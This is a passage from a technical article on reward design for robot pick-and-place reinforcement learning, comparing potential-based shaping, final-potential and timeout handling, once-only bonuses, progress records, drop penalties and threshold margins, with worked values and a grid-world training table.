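If success has a potential of 0, placing the object at step 30 is worth 0.74R. Holding it in the air until the time limit is worth more than placing it if R is below 0.54 with 200-step episodes, or below 2.45 with 50-step episodes. So with R = 1, shortening episodes from 200 steps to 50 to speed up training changes the best policy from placing the object to holding it.

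This is the drop-and-regrasp loop again, stretched over several episodes. Within an episode, the robot pays for dropping a lifted object. At the time limit, the reset puts the object back on the table, but no recorded step charges the robot for that. The next episode then offers the same reward again. (The learner adds up rewards one episode at a time, so it doesn't plan this loop. It only learns that ending an episode with the object in the air pays.)

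If the learner discounts rewards, the leftover potential has little effect in long episodes. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the potential at their limit of 324 steps, where γᵀ is about 0.04. They show that this can change the difference between two policies' returns by at most 2γᵀ times the largest absolute potential. With potentials between −1 and 1, that is less than 0.08, while reaching the goal quickly is worth nearly 1. Without discounting, a longer episode doesn't reduce this effect.

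### Why the final potential should be zero

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, uses a small example to show that potential-based shaping is not always safe. An agent in a state with potential 0 can end the episode in two ways. The good ending gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the bad ending gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the good ending is worth 100 + 10γ and the bad one 1,000γ, so an optimal agent chooses the bad one whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.10. At γ = 0.99, the bad ending is worth 990 and the good one 109.9.

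His solution is to set the potential of an episode's final state to 0. The leftover term then disappears, and shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to every episode. The same state keeps its usual potential when the robot passes through it in the middle of another episode. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, point out that the rule also covers episodes of varying length.

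The 1999 theorem did not rule out this mistake. Grześ writes that Ng, Harada and Russell required that an agent in a goal state receive no shaping reward, but didn't consider the potential of the goal state itself. That potential matters because it enters F on the step into the goal.

In his doctoral thesis, Grześ had proposed a different rule, setting F to 0 on the last step. He later rejected it because it only moves the problem back by one state. Under this rule, the shaping rewards add up to γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_{T−1}) − Φ(s₀), so the robot keeps the potential of the state before the last one. In the example, holding the object until step 200 would still be worth 0.41.

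*AtomicRL* uses this kind of rule, setting its shaping reward to zero on every step that ends an episode, including timeouts. If the robot places a lifted object, leaving out the final −3 has the same effect as raising R by 3, which is harmless in the example. But if a drop ends the episode, the robot keeps its reward for lifting. *AtomicRL* also gradually changes the weight of the shaping reward during training, so any leftover reward shrinks as that weight falls.

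Bahrpeyma points out that a learned potential needs an explicit rule for the last state. A model that estimates progress from camera images would probably output its highest value, rather than zero, for an image of a finished task.

Zero is the simplest safe value for the final potential, but not the only one. Forbes and colleagues show that the best policy stays the same if the expected value of γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φ_t never depends on the action at step t, where N is the step at which the episode ends. A final potential of 3/γᴺ would also work in the example, since it would add 3 to every episode's return. Forbes and colleagues use this freedom to turn other kinds of bonuses into potential-based ones, by subtracting at the end of an episode the bonuses the agent collected during it.

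The problem can also arise when agents learn together. Grześ describes a two-agent game in which one final state gives each agent a reward of −10. If that state has a large enough potential, reaching it becomes a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither agent can do better by changing only its own behavior. Two robots carrying a box could settle on a bad ending in the same way.

### Real deadlines and convenient cut-offs

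Whether to set the potential to zero at a time limit depends on whether the task itself has a deadline. If a conveyor belt carries the object out of reach after 200 steps, the deadline is real, and nothing the robot could have done later has any value. More often, the designer stops an episode after 200 steps just to start another with the object somewhere else. The task then has no deadline, and a robot holding the object in the air could still have placed it.

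In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) recommend that when the deadline is real, the learner should count the future after the last step as worth zero, and the robot's inputs should include the time remaining. When the cut-off is for convenience, they recommend that the learner add its own estimate of the value of the last state, which is called *bootstrapping*. Learners of this type already bootstrap at ordinary steps, so the only change is to keep doing it at the cut-off.

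The robot's observations need to include the time remaining because the same scene can have different values depending on it. In the example, the robot needs 22 more steps to place the object after lifting it, so the state just after the lift is worth 8.10 with 30 steps left before a real deadline and nothing with 10 left. If the observations leave out the time remaining, the learner averages these values.

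Pardo and colleagues demonstrate the difference in a grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20. Each move costs 1, staying put is free, and an episode lasts three steps. They trained three versions of the same learner:

- The standard version, which treated the time limit as an ending and couldn't see the time, always headed for the nearest goal, even when it was too far away to reach.
- The version that could see the time went to the nearest goal if it had enough steps left, and otherwise stayed put. This is the best policy if the deadline is real.
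- The version that bootstrapped at the limit learned to go for the more valuable goal, even though no training episode was long enough to reach it from most of the grid. This is the best policy if the task has no deadline.

The effect also appears in larger tasks. In a simulated task where a one-legged robot hops forward, the version that received the time as an input learned to throw itself forward just before the limit. This makes sense if the episode really ends there, but it is disastrous if the robot has to keep going. With bootstrapping, a robot trained in episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

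In their task closest to manipulation, a ball pushes a cube to a target, and the target then moves. Each target reached earns a reward of 1, there is no shaping reward, and the task never ends. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. The learner that bootstrapped at the cut-off reached far more targets than the standard one. Without bootstrapping, a learner assigns little value to being well positioned for the next target.

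*Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) reports that cutting episodes short biases value estimates more for policies with more recovery behavior. A robot that drops an object and picks it up again may be on its way to success when time runs out. Treating the cut-off as the end of the task counts its future value as zero, which makes the recovery look like a failure.

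Pardo and colleagues also found that old records of timeouts become misleading for learners that reuse stored experience, because the policy runs out of time in different states as it changes. In one grid world, storing more experience made a standard learner perform much worse but made almost no difference to a learner that bootstrapped at the time limit.

#### Combining the potential with bootstrapping

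The reward code either keeps or discards Φ(s_T), and the learning code either bootstraps or does not. Two of the four combinations are wrong for either kind of time limit.

Suppose time runs out while the robot is holding the object in the air, with the success reward of 10 still 21 steps away. The final state is worth 8.10 without shaping and 8.10 − 3 = 5.10 with it. The table gives the value the learner would record for the last step. If the learner bootstraps, this value is F + 0.99 × 5.10 ≈ F + 5.05.

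| | Learner bootstraps | Learner doesn't bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| **Program keeps Φ(s_T)** | −0.03 + 5.05 = 5.02. Correct for a convenient cut-off | −0.03. Overpays by γΦ(s_T) = 2.97 if the deadline is real |
| **Program sets Φ(s_T) to 0** | −3 + 5.05 = 2.05. Wrongly deducts γΦ(s_T) = 2.97 at a convenient cut-off | −3. Correct for a real deadline, if the robot can observe the time |

Shaping should lower each value by the potential of the state where the step begins, which is 3 here. The correct value is therefore 0.99 × 8.10 − 3 = 5.02 if the time limit is only a convenient cut-off, and 0 − 3 = −3 if it is a real deadline.

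Keeping the potential without bootstrapping produces the leftovers of 0.40 and 1.82. If the time limit is only a convenience, this combination is partly justified, because γΦ(s_T) takes the place of the missing estimate of future reward. It would be exactly right if Φ were the true value of the state. In the example, it adds 2.97, whereas bootstrapping would add 8.02.

Setting the potential to 0 while bootstrapping deducts the same potential twice, although it seems to follow both Grześ and Pardo and colleagues, because the learner's estimate of the final state is already lower by Φ(s_T). This can reverse the ranking of actions. Holding the object on the last step is worth 2.05, while dropping it is worth −3 + 0.99 × 7.40 ≈ 4.32, because a free object has no potential to deduct. A robot that can see the time should therefore learn to drop the object just before the cut-off. If it can't see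 the time, the extra deduction lowers its estimates for all states where timeouts are common, most of all for those furthest along in the task.

Grześ recommends a potential of 0 for episodes that stop after a fixed number of steps. This is compatible with keeping the ordinary potential when the learner bootstraps, because he assumes that the value of the final state is also 0, whereas a learner that bootstraps estimates that value as if the episode continued past the cut-off.

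A designer can easily end up with the wrong combination, because the two decisions are usually made in different programs. The simulated tasks that Pardo and colleagues used came with a time limit that the learner treated as an ordinary ending. To bootstrap correctly, they had to remove that limit from the task's code and also change the learning algorithm.

Bootstrapping can also hide a reward loop from someone who reads only the episode logs. Suppose the program still gives entry bonuses and cuts each episode off after 10 steps, just after the robot lifts and drops the object. No episode contains a second grasp, but at the cutoff the learner adds the estimated value of a free object, which includes the bonuses for grasping and lifting it again. The estimates therefore approach 29.2, the value of looping forever. A short time limit removes the loop only if the learner treats it as a real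 ending.

### Ending the episode on success

If the episode ends on success, the robot gives up every entry bonus it could still have collected, so R had to be above 35.8 to compete with the drop loop. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the same point about bonuses that repeat at every step, which can favor longer episodes or delayed endings.

A common response is to increase the success reward R. How large it has to be depends on the kind of bonus. If the robot earns w on every step while holding the object, holding it forever is worth w/(1 − γ). The robot also earns w while carrying the object to the goal, so finishing is better whenever R is above w/(1 − γ), regardless of the distance to the goal. With γ = 0.99, R must be above 100w.

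Entry bonuses are different, because a robot earns none on its way to the goal. When the robot is about to place the object, an R of 100 is enough to make finishing better than continuing to bob it. Just after the lift, with success 21 steps away, R has to be above the 123 worked out earlier. A designer should therefore check R just after the lift rather than at the last step.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation with Concept Networks* trains a simulated arm to stack a block on a cube and divides the task into separate skills. To encourage the robot to finish quickly, the lifting skill follows an explicit rule that the success bonus must be greater than everything the robot could earn by staying in any other state for the rest of the episode.

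The rule can still fail, depending on how the designer calculates what the robot would earn by not finishing. In this paper, all the rewards for lifting are multiplied by 1 − t/50, where t is the current step and 50 is the length of an episode. If the best other state earns w per step before this factor, staying there for the whole episode earns 25.5w. With a bonus just above 25.5w, the robot would earn more by finishing at once than by never finishing, but it would earn even more by finishing late. Ignoring the learner's own discount, a robot that could finish at step 0 would earn about 25.5w by doing so and about 31.75w by waiting until step 25.

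The bonus has to be at least 50w, the total without the time factor, to remove the robot's reason to wait. Each step of delay then reduces the bonus by at least as much as the robot gains by waiting. The paper's wording fits either calculation. It reports no failures in 500 test episodes, but a robot that waits and then succeeds would also have no failures.

Potential-based shaping removes the need for a large R, but it can make success look bad in a reward log. With R = 2 and a final potential of 0, the step that places the object pays 2 − 3 = −1. Placing it is still the best choice:

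| Choice with the lifted object | Value with F, R = 2 |
|---|---|
| Place it now | −1.00 |
| Drop it and start again | −1.54 |
| Hold it forever | −3.00 |

The robot has already received the reward for lifting, and it will eventually lose that reward whatever it does next. Placing the object is the only choice that immediately earns another reward in return.

A learner that is still training may avoid a step with a reward of −1. If a lifted object has a potential of 3, the learner expects 3 from it, but success gives only 2. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show more generally that adding a constant c to every potential except the final one lowers the reward for the last step by c. In one of their grid worlds, a shift of 1 makes the shaping reward for reaching the goal about −0.9, which cancels most of a success reward of at most 1.

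The simplest fix is to keep the highest potential below R. In the example, halving the potentials to 0, 0.5 and 1.5 changes the reward for placing the object from −1 to 0.5.

### Ending the episode on a drop

If a drop ends the episode, the robot can't grasp the object again, so the value of the drop loop falls from 29.2 to 2.80, the value of a single round. Ending the episode also saves training time the robot might otherwise spend chasing an object it has knocked away. The concept-network paper similarly ends a stacking episode if the block touches the ground, and a lifting episode if the block moves too far sideways from where it started.

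Ending the episode when the object is dropped only partly fixes the problem with entry bonuses, because the bobbing loop still earns 93.7. The learner also has to treat the drop as a terminal state. If it bootstraps from the dropped object instead, its value estimate includes the bonuses for grasping and lifting the object again, which restores the incentive to drop it.

Ending an episode on a drop also removes the recovery practice that An and colleagues deliberately gave their robots. If every drop leads to a reset, the robot only encounters objects in their starting positions. It may not learn to handle one that has rolled against a wall or landed on its side. A designer can partly make up for this by starting episodes with objects in such positions.

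Strict endings can also slow learning. In the concept-network paper, the limit on sideways movement was meant to encourage a straight lift, but it made a good policy harder to find. In at least one training run, the robot hadn't learned to lift the block after 7.5 million steps, whereas orienting the gripper and stacking took about 2 to 3 million.

#### When the robot stops lifting

If dropping an object ends the episode and forfeits all later reward, a robot may learn not to lift it. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 0.05 for every step it holds the object, with R = 10. Holding the object on the table forever is worth 5. Lifting it and successfully carrying it to the goal is worth 8.93, but if the robot drops it one step after the lift, the attempt is worth only 0.15.

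If dropping the object ends the episode, the robot should try to lift it only if its chance of success is above 55%. If the episode continues, the robot can grasp the object again a few steps later, so a 7% chance is enough. Early in training, a policy's chance of success is probably between these two values, so the rule for drops can determine whether it ever practices lifting.

Matched shaping with no other rewards removes the problem, because any chance of success then makes lifting worthwhile. A penalty for drops brings the problem back. With a penalty of 10, lifting is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 55%, with or without the shaping. This matches the earlier figure only by coincidence.

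A penalty for every step has the opposite effect, because a drop that ends the episode also ends the penalties. At 0.02 per step, a robot that fails to place the object within 200 steps loses 1.73, while one that drops it at step 9 loses 0.19. If the robot has little chance of success, dropping the object early is the better policy.

#### Bonuses that survive the drop

Potential-based shaping should subtract 3 from the reward when the robot drops a lifted object, but this can fail if the program ends the episode too soon. Suppose the program treats the gripper opening as a drop and ends the episode while the object is still in the air. A potential based on height is still 3 in that final state. If the program doesn't replace it with 0, the robot keeps a discounted reward of 3 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 2.71.

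Placing the object is worth 0.74R, so when R is below about 3.7, the robot does better by lifting the object and letting go. It can repeat this after each reset, which is the fastest form of the loop across episodes because each round takes ten steps instead of a full episode. Setting F to 0 on the last step would have nearly the same result, leaving 2.74 for the drop.

#### Negative potentials and failures

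If the other potentials are negative, setting the final potential to 0 gives the robot a positive shaping reward for reaching any terminal state, including a failure, because the potential increases to 0.

With shifted potentials of −3 for a free object, −2 for a grasped one and 0 for a lifted one, knocking a free object off the table gives a shaping reward of 0 + 3 = 3 if this ends the episode. Grasping it gives only 0.99 × (−2) + 3 = 1.02. Khabibullaev and Dandekar describe the same effect in a grid world with lava. With a potential based on straight-line distance, stepping into the lava from halfway to the goal gives about 0.5, while the best possible step toward the goal gives about 0.12.

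In theory, this doesn't encourage failure. Shaping adds the same total, −Φ(s₀), to every episode that reaches a terminal state, so successful and failed episodes differ only in the success reward. But an agent has to learn this through training, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar saw more deaths early on.

The theory itself no longer holds if the program also mishandles the time limit. With the shifted potentials, knocking the object off the table earns a total of 3. If the program keeps the potential at the limit and the learner doesn't bootstrap, leaving the object alone for 200 steps earns 3 − 0.40 = 2.60. A robot that can't yet place the object then earns more by knocking it off the table than by leaving it alone.

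Positive potentials below R give the more intuitive rewards. With potentials of 0, 1 and 3 and R = 10, the reward is 7 for placing a lifted object, −3 for losing it, and 0 for knocking a free object off the table.

### Keeping the final potential on purpose

Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, argue that the final potential shouldn't always be zero. If the only task reward is for success and the final potential is 0, every failed episode from the same starting state has the same return. This is close to the objection Xu and colleagues raised. If the final potential is kept, the returns of failed episodes can differ. With T = 200, an episode that ends with a lifted object scores 0.40, and one that ends with a free object scores 0.

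They call this a persistent bias for exploration. The leftover at the end of an episode is part of the return, so repeated failure doesn't remove it, as it would the initial estimate that ordinary shaping gives the learner.

The drawback is that the best policy can change, as Grześ showed. Cipollone and colleagues accept this change during exploration and train a second learner to correct it. The first learner receives the shaped reward and chooses all the actions. The second learns from the same experience but receives only the task's own reward, and its policy is the final result. They prove that this policy approaches the best one for the original task as experience accumulates, as long as the first learner keeps trying every action in every state.

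In a simulated building with eight rooms, shaping that kept the final potential led to noticeably faster learning than shaping that set it to 0. Both versions took their potential from a simplified map that treated each room or region as a single state. Keeping the final potential also worked despite errors in the map, such as a nonexistent passage to the goal, although larger errors slowed learning.

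The comparison involved only navigation, so it is uncertain how far this carries over to a robot arm. That also depends on how the learner treats timeouts. If the time limit is set only for convenience and the learner bootstraps when it is reached, keeping the potential at that point is correct and setting it to zero is a mistake. Comparing the two would then measure the harm done by wrongly deducting the potential.

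The second learner has practical limits too. It requires an *off-policy* algorithm, which can learn from actions that another policy chose. Several popular algorithms for training robots, including PPO, aren't designed for this. The proof also guarantees the right result only eventually, which may take more training than is realistic. For example, if the first learner settles on holding the object in the air until time runs out, the second will have few successful placements to learn from.

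A designer who uses a large success reward may not need the second learner. With a success reward of R = 10 and a time limit of T = 200, placing the object is worth 7.40 and holding it until the limit is worth 0.40, so placing is still better even if the final potential is kept. With R = 1 and T = 50, placing is worth 0.74 and holding 1.82, so the first learner would explore with a policy that holds the object instead of placing it.

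## Other ways to stop a bonus being paid twice

Potential-based shaping removes the loop, but the designer has to set the discount factor and the final potential correctly. Many published designs use a simpler rule. The table applies the common rules to the pick-and-place example, with γ = 0.99, R = 10 and no time limit.

| Rule | Place at step 30 | Lift and hold forever | Drop and regrasp forever | Bob across the lift threshold forever |
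|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry bonuses, no repair | 10.2 | 2.8 | 29.2 | 93.7 |
| Each bonus once per episode | 10.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Reward only for a new highest stage | 10.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Entry bonuses and a penalty of 3 per drop | 10.2 | 2.8 | 0.58 | 93.7 |
| 1 per step while holding the object | 28.5 | 95.1 | 39.2 | 95.1 |
| 0.01 per step while grasped, 0.03 while lifted | 8.0 | 2.8 | 0.58 | 1.9 |
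| Entry bonuses with a margin on the lift threshold | 10.2 | 2.8 | 29.2 | 32.5 |

### Paying each bonus once per episode

The program keeps one flag per bonus, sets it when it gives the bonus, and clears it at the next reset. The first grasp and lift earn 2.80 as before, and every later round earns zero. Placing the object immediately is then the best of the four behaviors for any positive R.

Once-only bonuses can still change which policy is best, but they add between 0 and 2.80 to any policy's return, so the policy they favor can earn at most 2.80 less from the task itself than the best policy without bonuses. For example, pushing the object closer first lets the robot place it at step 28, two steps sooner than the usual route. But the bonuses then arrive later, so this route returns 9.95, compared with 10.19 for the usual one, and the robot takes the slower route.

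In *Fiatlux*, Bushuyeu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use once-only bonuses in a simulated task where a humanoid climbs a ladder and replaces a light bulb. The robot receives a reward of 5 on the first step at which the fresh bulb is seated. They point out that a seated bulb stays seated, so a reward at every step would encourage the robot to wait instead of finishing. Episodes last up to 72,000 steps. At 5 per step, a robot that seated the bulb halfway through a full-length episode and then stood still would collect about 180,000, while a perfect run under the once-only rule scores at most 55.

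*Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* does not make clear whether one of its bonuses is given only once. The reward for a grasping skill includes 1 whenever the gripper is "aligned", meaning close to the cube and pointing at it. An automatic grasp starts only if the fingers are also turned the right way. Read literally, the formula lets a robot stay aligned with its fingers turned the wrong way and collect 0.98 per step after a small step penalty. Over 200 steps that is worth about 85, compared with 10 for a successful grasp. The trained skill succeeded in 94% of tests, so either the code gives this bonus only once or the policy never found this way to collect it repeatedly.

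### Paying only for a new record

For a continuous quantity such as height, the equivalent rule is to reward only improvements on the best value so far in the episode:

r = c × max(0, x − x_max).

The loop's sum is then zero after the first round.

The same paper uses this rule for lifting a cube, with c = 500 per meter, to keep the robot from collecting the reward repeatedly. An earlier version rewarded the cube's absolute height at every step, and the robot exploited it by hovering at an intermediate height without finishing. Even 0.1 per step for hovering would be worth 8.7 over a 200-step episode, more than the success bonus of 5.

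Rewarding each new record encourages the policy to overshoot. Suppose the example's lift bonus becomes 0.2 per centimeter of new height. Raising the object 10 cm higher than necessary then adds nearly 2 to the return, and if this takes ten steps, the delay reduces the return by only about 0.8. The designer should therefore stop rewarding new height once the object reaches the height the task requires. In the paper's comparison run, where one policy learns the whole task, the progress measure stops at 1.

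Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *ContactExplorer*, use records in both directions to train robot hands. In their retrieval and grasping tasks, the program remembers the shortest distance so far between each point on the hand and the object, and between the object and its goal. The reward for new progress toward the goal is

60 × g × max(0, d_min − d),

where d is the object's distance from the goal in meters, d_min is the previous minimum, and g is 1 if the object is touching only permitted surfaces and 0 otherwise. The records start at 0.30 m for the hand and 0.60 m for the goal, so these two terms can't total more than 6 and 36 in an episode. The success bonus is 4,000, which leaves little room for the progress terms to distort the policy.

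Liu and colleagues also reward unusual contacts between fingers and parts of the object. A contact's novelty is 1/√(n + 1), where n is the number of earlier contacts of that kind in a similar situation, so the fourth counts half as much as the first. The robot earns a reward only when average novelty exceeds its previous high for the episode, and the reward is based on the increase. With this reward and a related one for reaching toward unfamiliar contacts, average success over seven tasks rose from 58% to 86%. The baseline's task rewards were also given only for new records, so the gain doesn't show that this rule works better than other ways to stop repeated bonuses. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less suited to tasks with repeated contacts, since familiar contacts earn little.

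Sometimes a designer can't reliably measure setbacks. *RARM* (2026) estimates progress by matching video of the robot to a demonstration. When the robot fails, the match usually becomes uncertain instead of pointing to an earlier moment in the demonstration. The program then keeps the last confident estimate and rewards only a higher one. A potential would need to fall at that point, but an uncertain match doesn't show by how much.

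#### Penalizing every step without a record

*APEX* (2026), which trains humanoids to climb onto high platforms, uses a penalty instead of a bonus. The robot is penalized on every step that doesn't beat its best progress so far. Repeating earlier progress therefore adds up to a negative reward, which favors recovering quickly from a setback.

The size of the improvement doesn't matter, and *APEX* presents this as an advantage because the robot has no reason to rush. But it could also lead the robot to move too slowly. An arm with 10 cm to lift could rise half a millimeter per step and avoid the penalty for 200 steps. A discounted success reward would give it a reason to go faster.

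#### Credit that survives a failure

Bushuyeu and colleagues use a record for climbing the ladder but not for throwing away the old bulb. They explain that with a record, the robot could carry the bulb almost to the crate, drop it, and keep nearly all the credit. For the bulb they use plain differences in potential, so the robot loses the credit it earned by approaching the crate if it moves away again.

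A fall from the ladder ends the episode and brings a separate penalty with a weight of 200, while new height has a weight of 500 per meter. If the program scales both in the same way, a robot that climbs more than 40 cm and then falls still gains more reward than it loses. It can't repeat this within an episode, and finishing earns much more because of the success bonus, but a robot that can't yet finish has little incentive to climb carefully. The policies whose scores they report weren't trained with these rewards, so they haven't tested either choice.

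### What happens after an accidental drop

The main weakness of once-only bonuses and records is that they don't help the robot recover after a drop. If the object slips at step 9, grasping and lifting it again earn nothing, and the next reward is the success reward, 30 steps after the robot starts again. A robot that has learned to place objects will still recover, because success is worth 7.40 when it starts again, but one that has never succeeded has no reward to guide it for the rest of the episode.

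Potentials that depend on history also have the second problem, that the same scene has two values. A free object is worth 10.19 at the start of an episode, when both bonuses are still available, and 7.40 after a drop, but a learner that can't see the flags has only one estimate for both.

This can bring back the incentive to drop the object. Just after the lift, carrying on is worth 8.10 and dropping is really worth 7.32. But a learner that bootstraps calculates the value of dropping from its estimate for a free object. If more than about 28% of its experience with free objects comes from before the first grasp, that estimate is above 8.18, and dropping looks better than carrying on. A policy that rarely drops anything is the most prone to this error, because nearly all of its experience with free objects comes from before the first grasp. Once it starts dropping objects, the new experience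 lowers the estimate, so the policy may alternate between dropping and carrying on. Learners that rely more on the rewards that actually followed an action should be less affected.

The fix is again to add the record to the inputs, either as one flag per bonus or as the highest value so far. Miller and colleagues, who reward their humanoid for moving an object through waypoints in order, similarly include the fraction of the path completed in the policy's inputs. Neither Liu and colleagues' list of inputs nor the list for the cube-lifting task includes the record. Training can still succeed without it, since the single policy for the whole cube-lifting task met its training target in 14 of 15 runs.

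Hiding the record from the network may have a small benefit. Without the flags, the network can't distinguish a dropped object from a new one, so it will probably grasp both in the same way, even though grasping the dropped object no longer earns a bonus. If it receives the flags as input, it could treat the situation after a drop as new, and it gets less practice there.

Potential-based shaping avoids both problems. It subtracts reward when the robot drops the object, so it can reward the robot for grasping and lifting it again, and the second attempt gets the same guidance as the first. An object that isn't held also has the same potential before a grasp as after a drop, so the learner needs no record. *Event2Reward* learns a potential that is likewise meant to reflect recoveries.

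### Charging for the drop

A designer can keep the entry bonuses and subtract their total, 3, when the robot drops a lifted object. Each round of the drop loop then earns the same as it does with plain differences in potential, which is zero without discounting and a gain of 0.056 with it.

A penalty of 3.07 would make this loop's sum negative, but the penalty would have to be larger if the robot held the object for longer before dropping it. In the example the gain is harmless anyway, because the robot gets more by lifting the object once and keeping it, and more still by placing it. Unlike plain differences with a final potential of 0, this rule deducts nothing on success, so the robot has no reason to stall.

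The penalty has to match the bonuses the robot has collected. Losing an object that the robot has grasped but not lifted should carry a penalty of 1, not 3. Lowering an object below the lift threshold should carry a penalty of 2, or the bobbing loop keeps its full value of 93.7. With all these penalties added, the bonuses and penalties together equal plain differences in potential, except at the end of the episode. The policy needs to observe only the current stage.

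Combining a drop penalty with once-only bonuses discourages recovery, because another attempt after the first drop earns no bonuses and still risks the penalty of 3. If every failure is a drop just after the lift, trying again is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 27%. With entry bonuses and the same penalty, trying again is worthwhile at any chance of success.

The program also has to distinguish a drop from a correct release. Bushuyeu and colleagues end the episode when the old bulb falls below 15 cm, but only if it is outside the crate. Without that exception, releasing the bulb into the crate would count as a drop.

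### Paying for every step in a stage

With a per-step stage reward, the robot can collect reward by holding still instead of repeatedly dropping and regrasping the object, but a small enough reward limits how much it can collect this way. Suppose the reward is (1 − γ)Φ per step, where Φ is 1 for a grasped object and 3 for a lifted one. With γ = 0.99, that gives 0.01 and 0.03 per step. The discounted total for holding the lifted object forever is at most 3, whatever γ is. Every behavior, including the stall that Tan and colleagues warn about, has the same discounted total as with plain differences.

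Mattes, Abdeldayem and colleagues (2026), in *Object Count Generalization Is an Interface Problem*, combine a reward of this size with once-only bonuses. They start with a robot that can place one cube and train it to arrange many. With N cubes, the rewards are:

- 2(1 − γ) × the fraction of cubes currently in place, at every step
- 2.6/N the first time each cube reaches its place
- 4γ once, when all the cubes are in place, which also ends the episode

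Keeping cubes in place forever is worth at most 2, and finishing is worth almost 4, so the robot never gains by leaving the last cube out. The discount factor is γ = 1 − 3/D, where D is the episode's length in steps. This keeps the balance between the rewards the same for any number of cubes.

The per-step reward also fixes the main weakness of once-only bonuses. If the robot knocks a cube out of place, it loses that cube's share of the reward until it puts the cube back, so recovery earns something even though the first-placement bonus is gone. This share is small. An episode with ten cubes has 4,000 steps, and the robot loses only about 0.007 in per-step reward if a cube is out of place for 2.3 seconds, the length of a typical attempt. Near the end of the task, it loses about 0.14 if the completion bonus is delayed by the same time, so most of the incentive to be careful comes from the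 completion bonus.

In tests with thirty cubes in stacks of three, cubes were knocked out of place 126 times per episode on average, and the robot put most of them back. If the program had given the placement bonus every time, 126 repeat placements would have added about 11 to the reward before discounting, compared with 4 for finishing. The robot, trained with at most seven cubes, completed 98% of episodes with ten cubes and 48% with thirty. The robot's listed inputs include whether other cubes are in place but not which bonuses it has already received.

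#### A height reward that applies only during a grasp

*Comparing Task Simplifications to Learn Closed-Loop Object Picking Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the robot a reward of 1 plus 1,000 times the change in its height in meters at each step while the program detects a grasp. If the robot raises a held object and lowers it again, the height rewards cancel out, leaving only the 1 per step. But because the height term applies only during a detected grasp, the robot could raise the object 1 cm for a reward of 10, let go, lower its empty gripper without a penalty, and grasp again to repeat the loop.

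The shift to negative rewards described earlier prevents this. The robot can rise by at most 1 cm per step, so it can earn at most 11 per step. The program subtracts 11 at every step, so the reward is never positive and the robot does better by ending the episode early. This is safe here because only success or the time limit ends the episode.

### A margin between the thresholds

The program can also make a condition harder to trigger again. In Fiatlux, a bulb counts as seated when its plug comes within 4 mm of the right position along the socket. It comes loose only after a sustained pull past 15 mm, so a small knock can't unseat and reseat it.

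In the example, suppose the object counts as lifted above 10 cm and stops counting only below 5 cm, and the robot needs three steps to cover that distance. Bobbing then takes six steps per round instead of two, so its value falls from 93.7 to 32.5, which is still three times the value of placing the object. Placing becomes better only if a round takes at least 23 steps. The margin doesn't affect the drop loop, because a dropped object falls through both thresholds. The policy also needs to observe whether the object currently counts as lifted, since an object at 7 cm could be in either state.

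A similar method is to require the robot to hold a condition for some time before it gets the bonus. *Learning In-Hand Object Reaching to General 6D Poses* gives its one-time bonus only after 20 consecutive steps in the target position. If the example's lift bonus also required 20 consecutive steps but could be earned repeatedly, each round of bobbing would take 21 steps, and bobbing would be worth 9.0, compared with 9.9 for placing the object. The robot could still collect the grasp bonus by opening and closing its gripper, so that bonus would need a similar rule. The policy would also need to observe how long the condition has held.

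### Choosing a repair

Margins help against sensor noise whichever other repair the designer chooses. Potential-based shaping is the best default if the program can measure setbacks reliably. Otherwise, once-only bonuses or records are a reasonable choice, with a success reward much larger than their total.

| Repair | Sum of a repeated loop | New incentive | What the policy must observe | Best suited to |
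|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | Zero from a state with potential 0 | None, if the discount and final potential are right | Current stage | Tasks where drops and recoveries are common |
| Once-only bonus | Zero after the first round | To collect bonuses early, with no reward for recovery | Which bonuses it has received | Stages that the robot rarely loses |
| New record only | Zero after the first round | To overshoot, unless the record has a cap | The record so far | Progress estimates that can't measure setbacks |
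| Drop penalty equal to the bonuses | Slightly positive with discounting | To avoid lifting, if the penalty is too large | Current stage | Drops that are easy to detect |
| Per-step stage reward | Positive, even when holding still | To stall, unless success is worth more | Current stage | Arrangements the robot has to maintain |
| Threshold margin | Positive, but smaller per step | To make larger movements across the margin | Whether the condition is currently true | Noisy sensors, alongside another repair |

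## What training experiments show, and how to test for loops

The calculations so far identify which behavior earns the most under a given reward, but they don't show whether a learning algorithm will find it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar studied this in November 2026 by training agents in small grid worlds with several kinds of shaping. They preregistered their main comparisons, choosing the measures and statistical tests before the runs began.

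### Clipped progress in a grid world

The agent starts in one corner of a 9 × 9 grid and has to reach the opposite corner within 324 steps. A barrier with a single gap crosses the grid. The barrier is a wall in one task and lava in the other, and stepping into the lava ends the episode with no reward. The layout changes every episode. The agent has no memory and sees only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 window of cells. Reaching the goal earns a reward of up to 1, and less if the agent is slow.

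All 160 runs used the learning algorithm PPO with the same settings for 3 million steps. Only the reward differed. Each condition had ten runs with different random seeds. These are the main results with the 7 × 7 view:

| Reward added to the success reward | Wall: average success over training | Wall: runs that never learned | Lava: average success over training | Lava: runs that never learned |
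|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0 of 10 | 0.56 | 1 of 10 |
| F, with straight-line distance as the potential | 0.90 | 0 of 10 | 0.45 | 3 of 10 |
| F, with shortest-path distance as the potential | 0.88 | 0 of 10 | 0.84 | 0 of 10 |
| Clipped progress, with straight-line distance | 0.00 | 10 of 10 | 0.00 | 10 of 10 |

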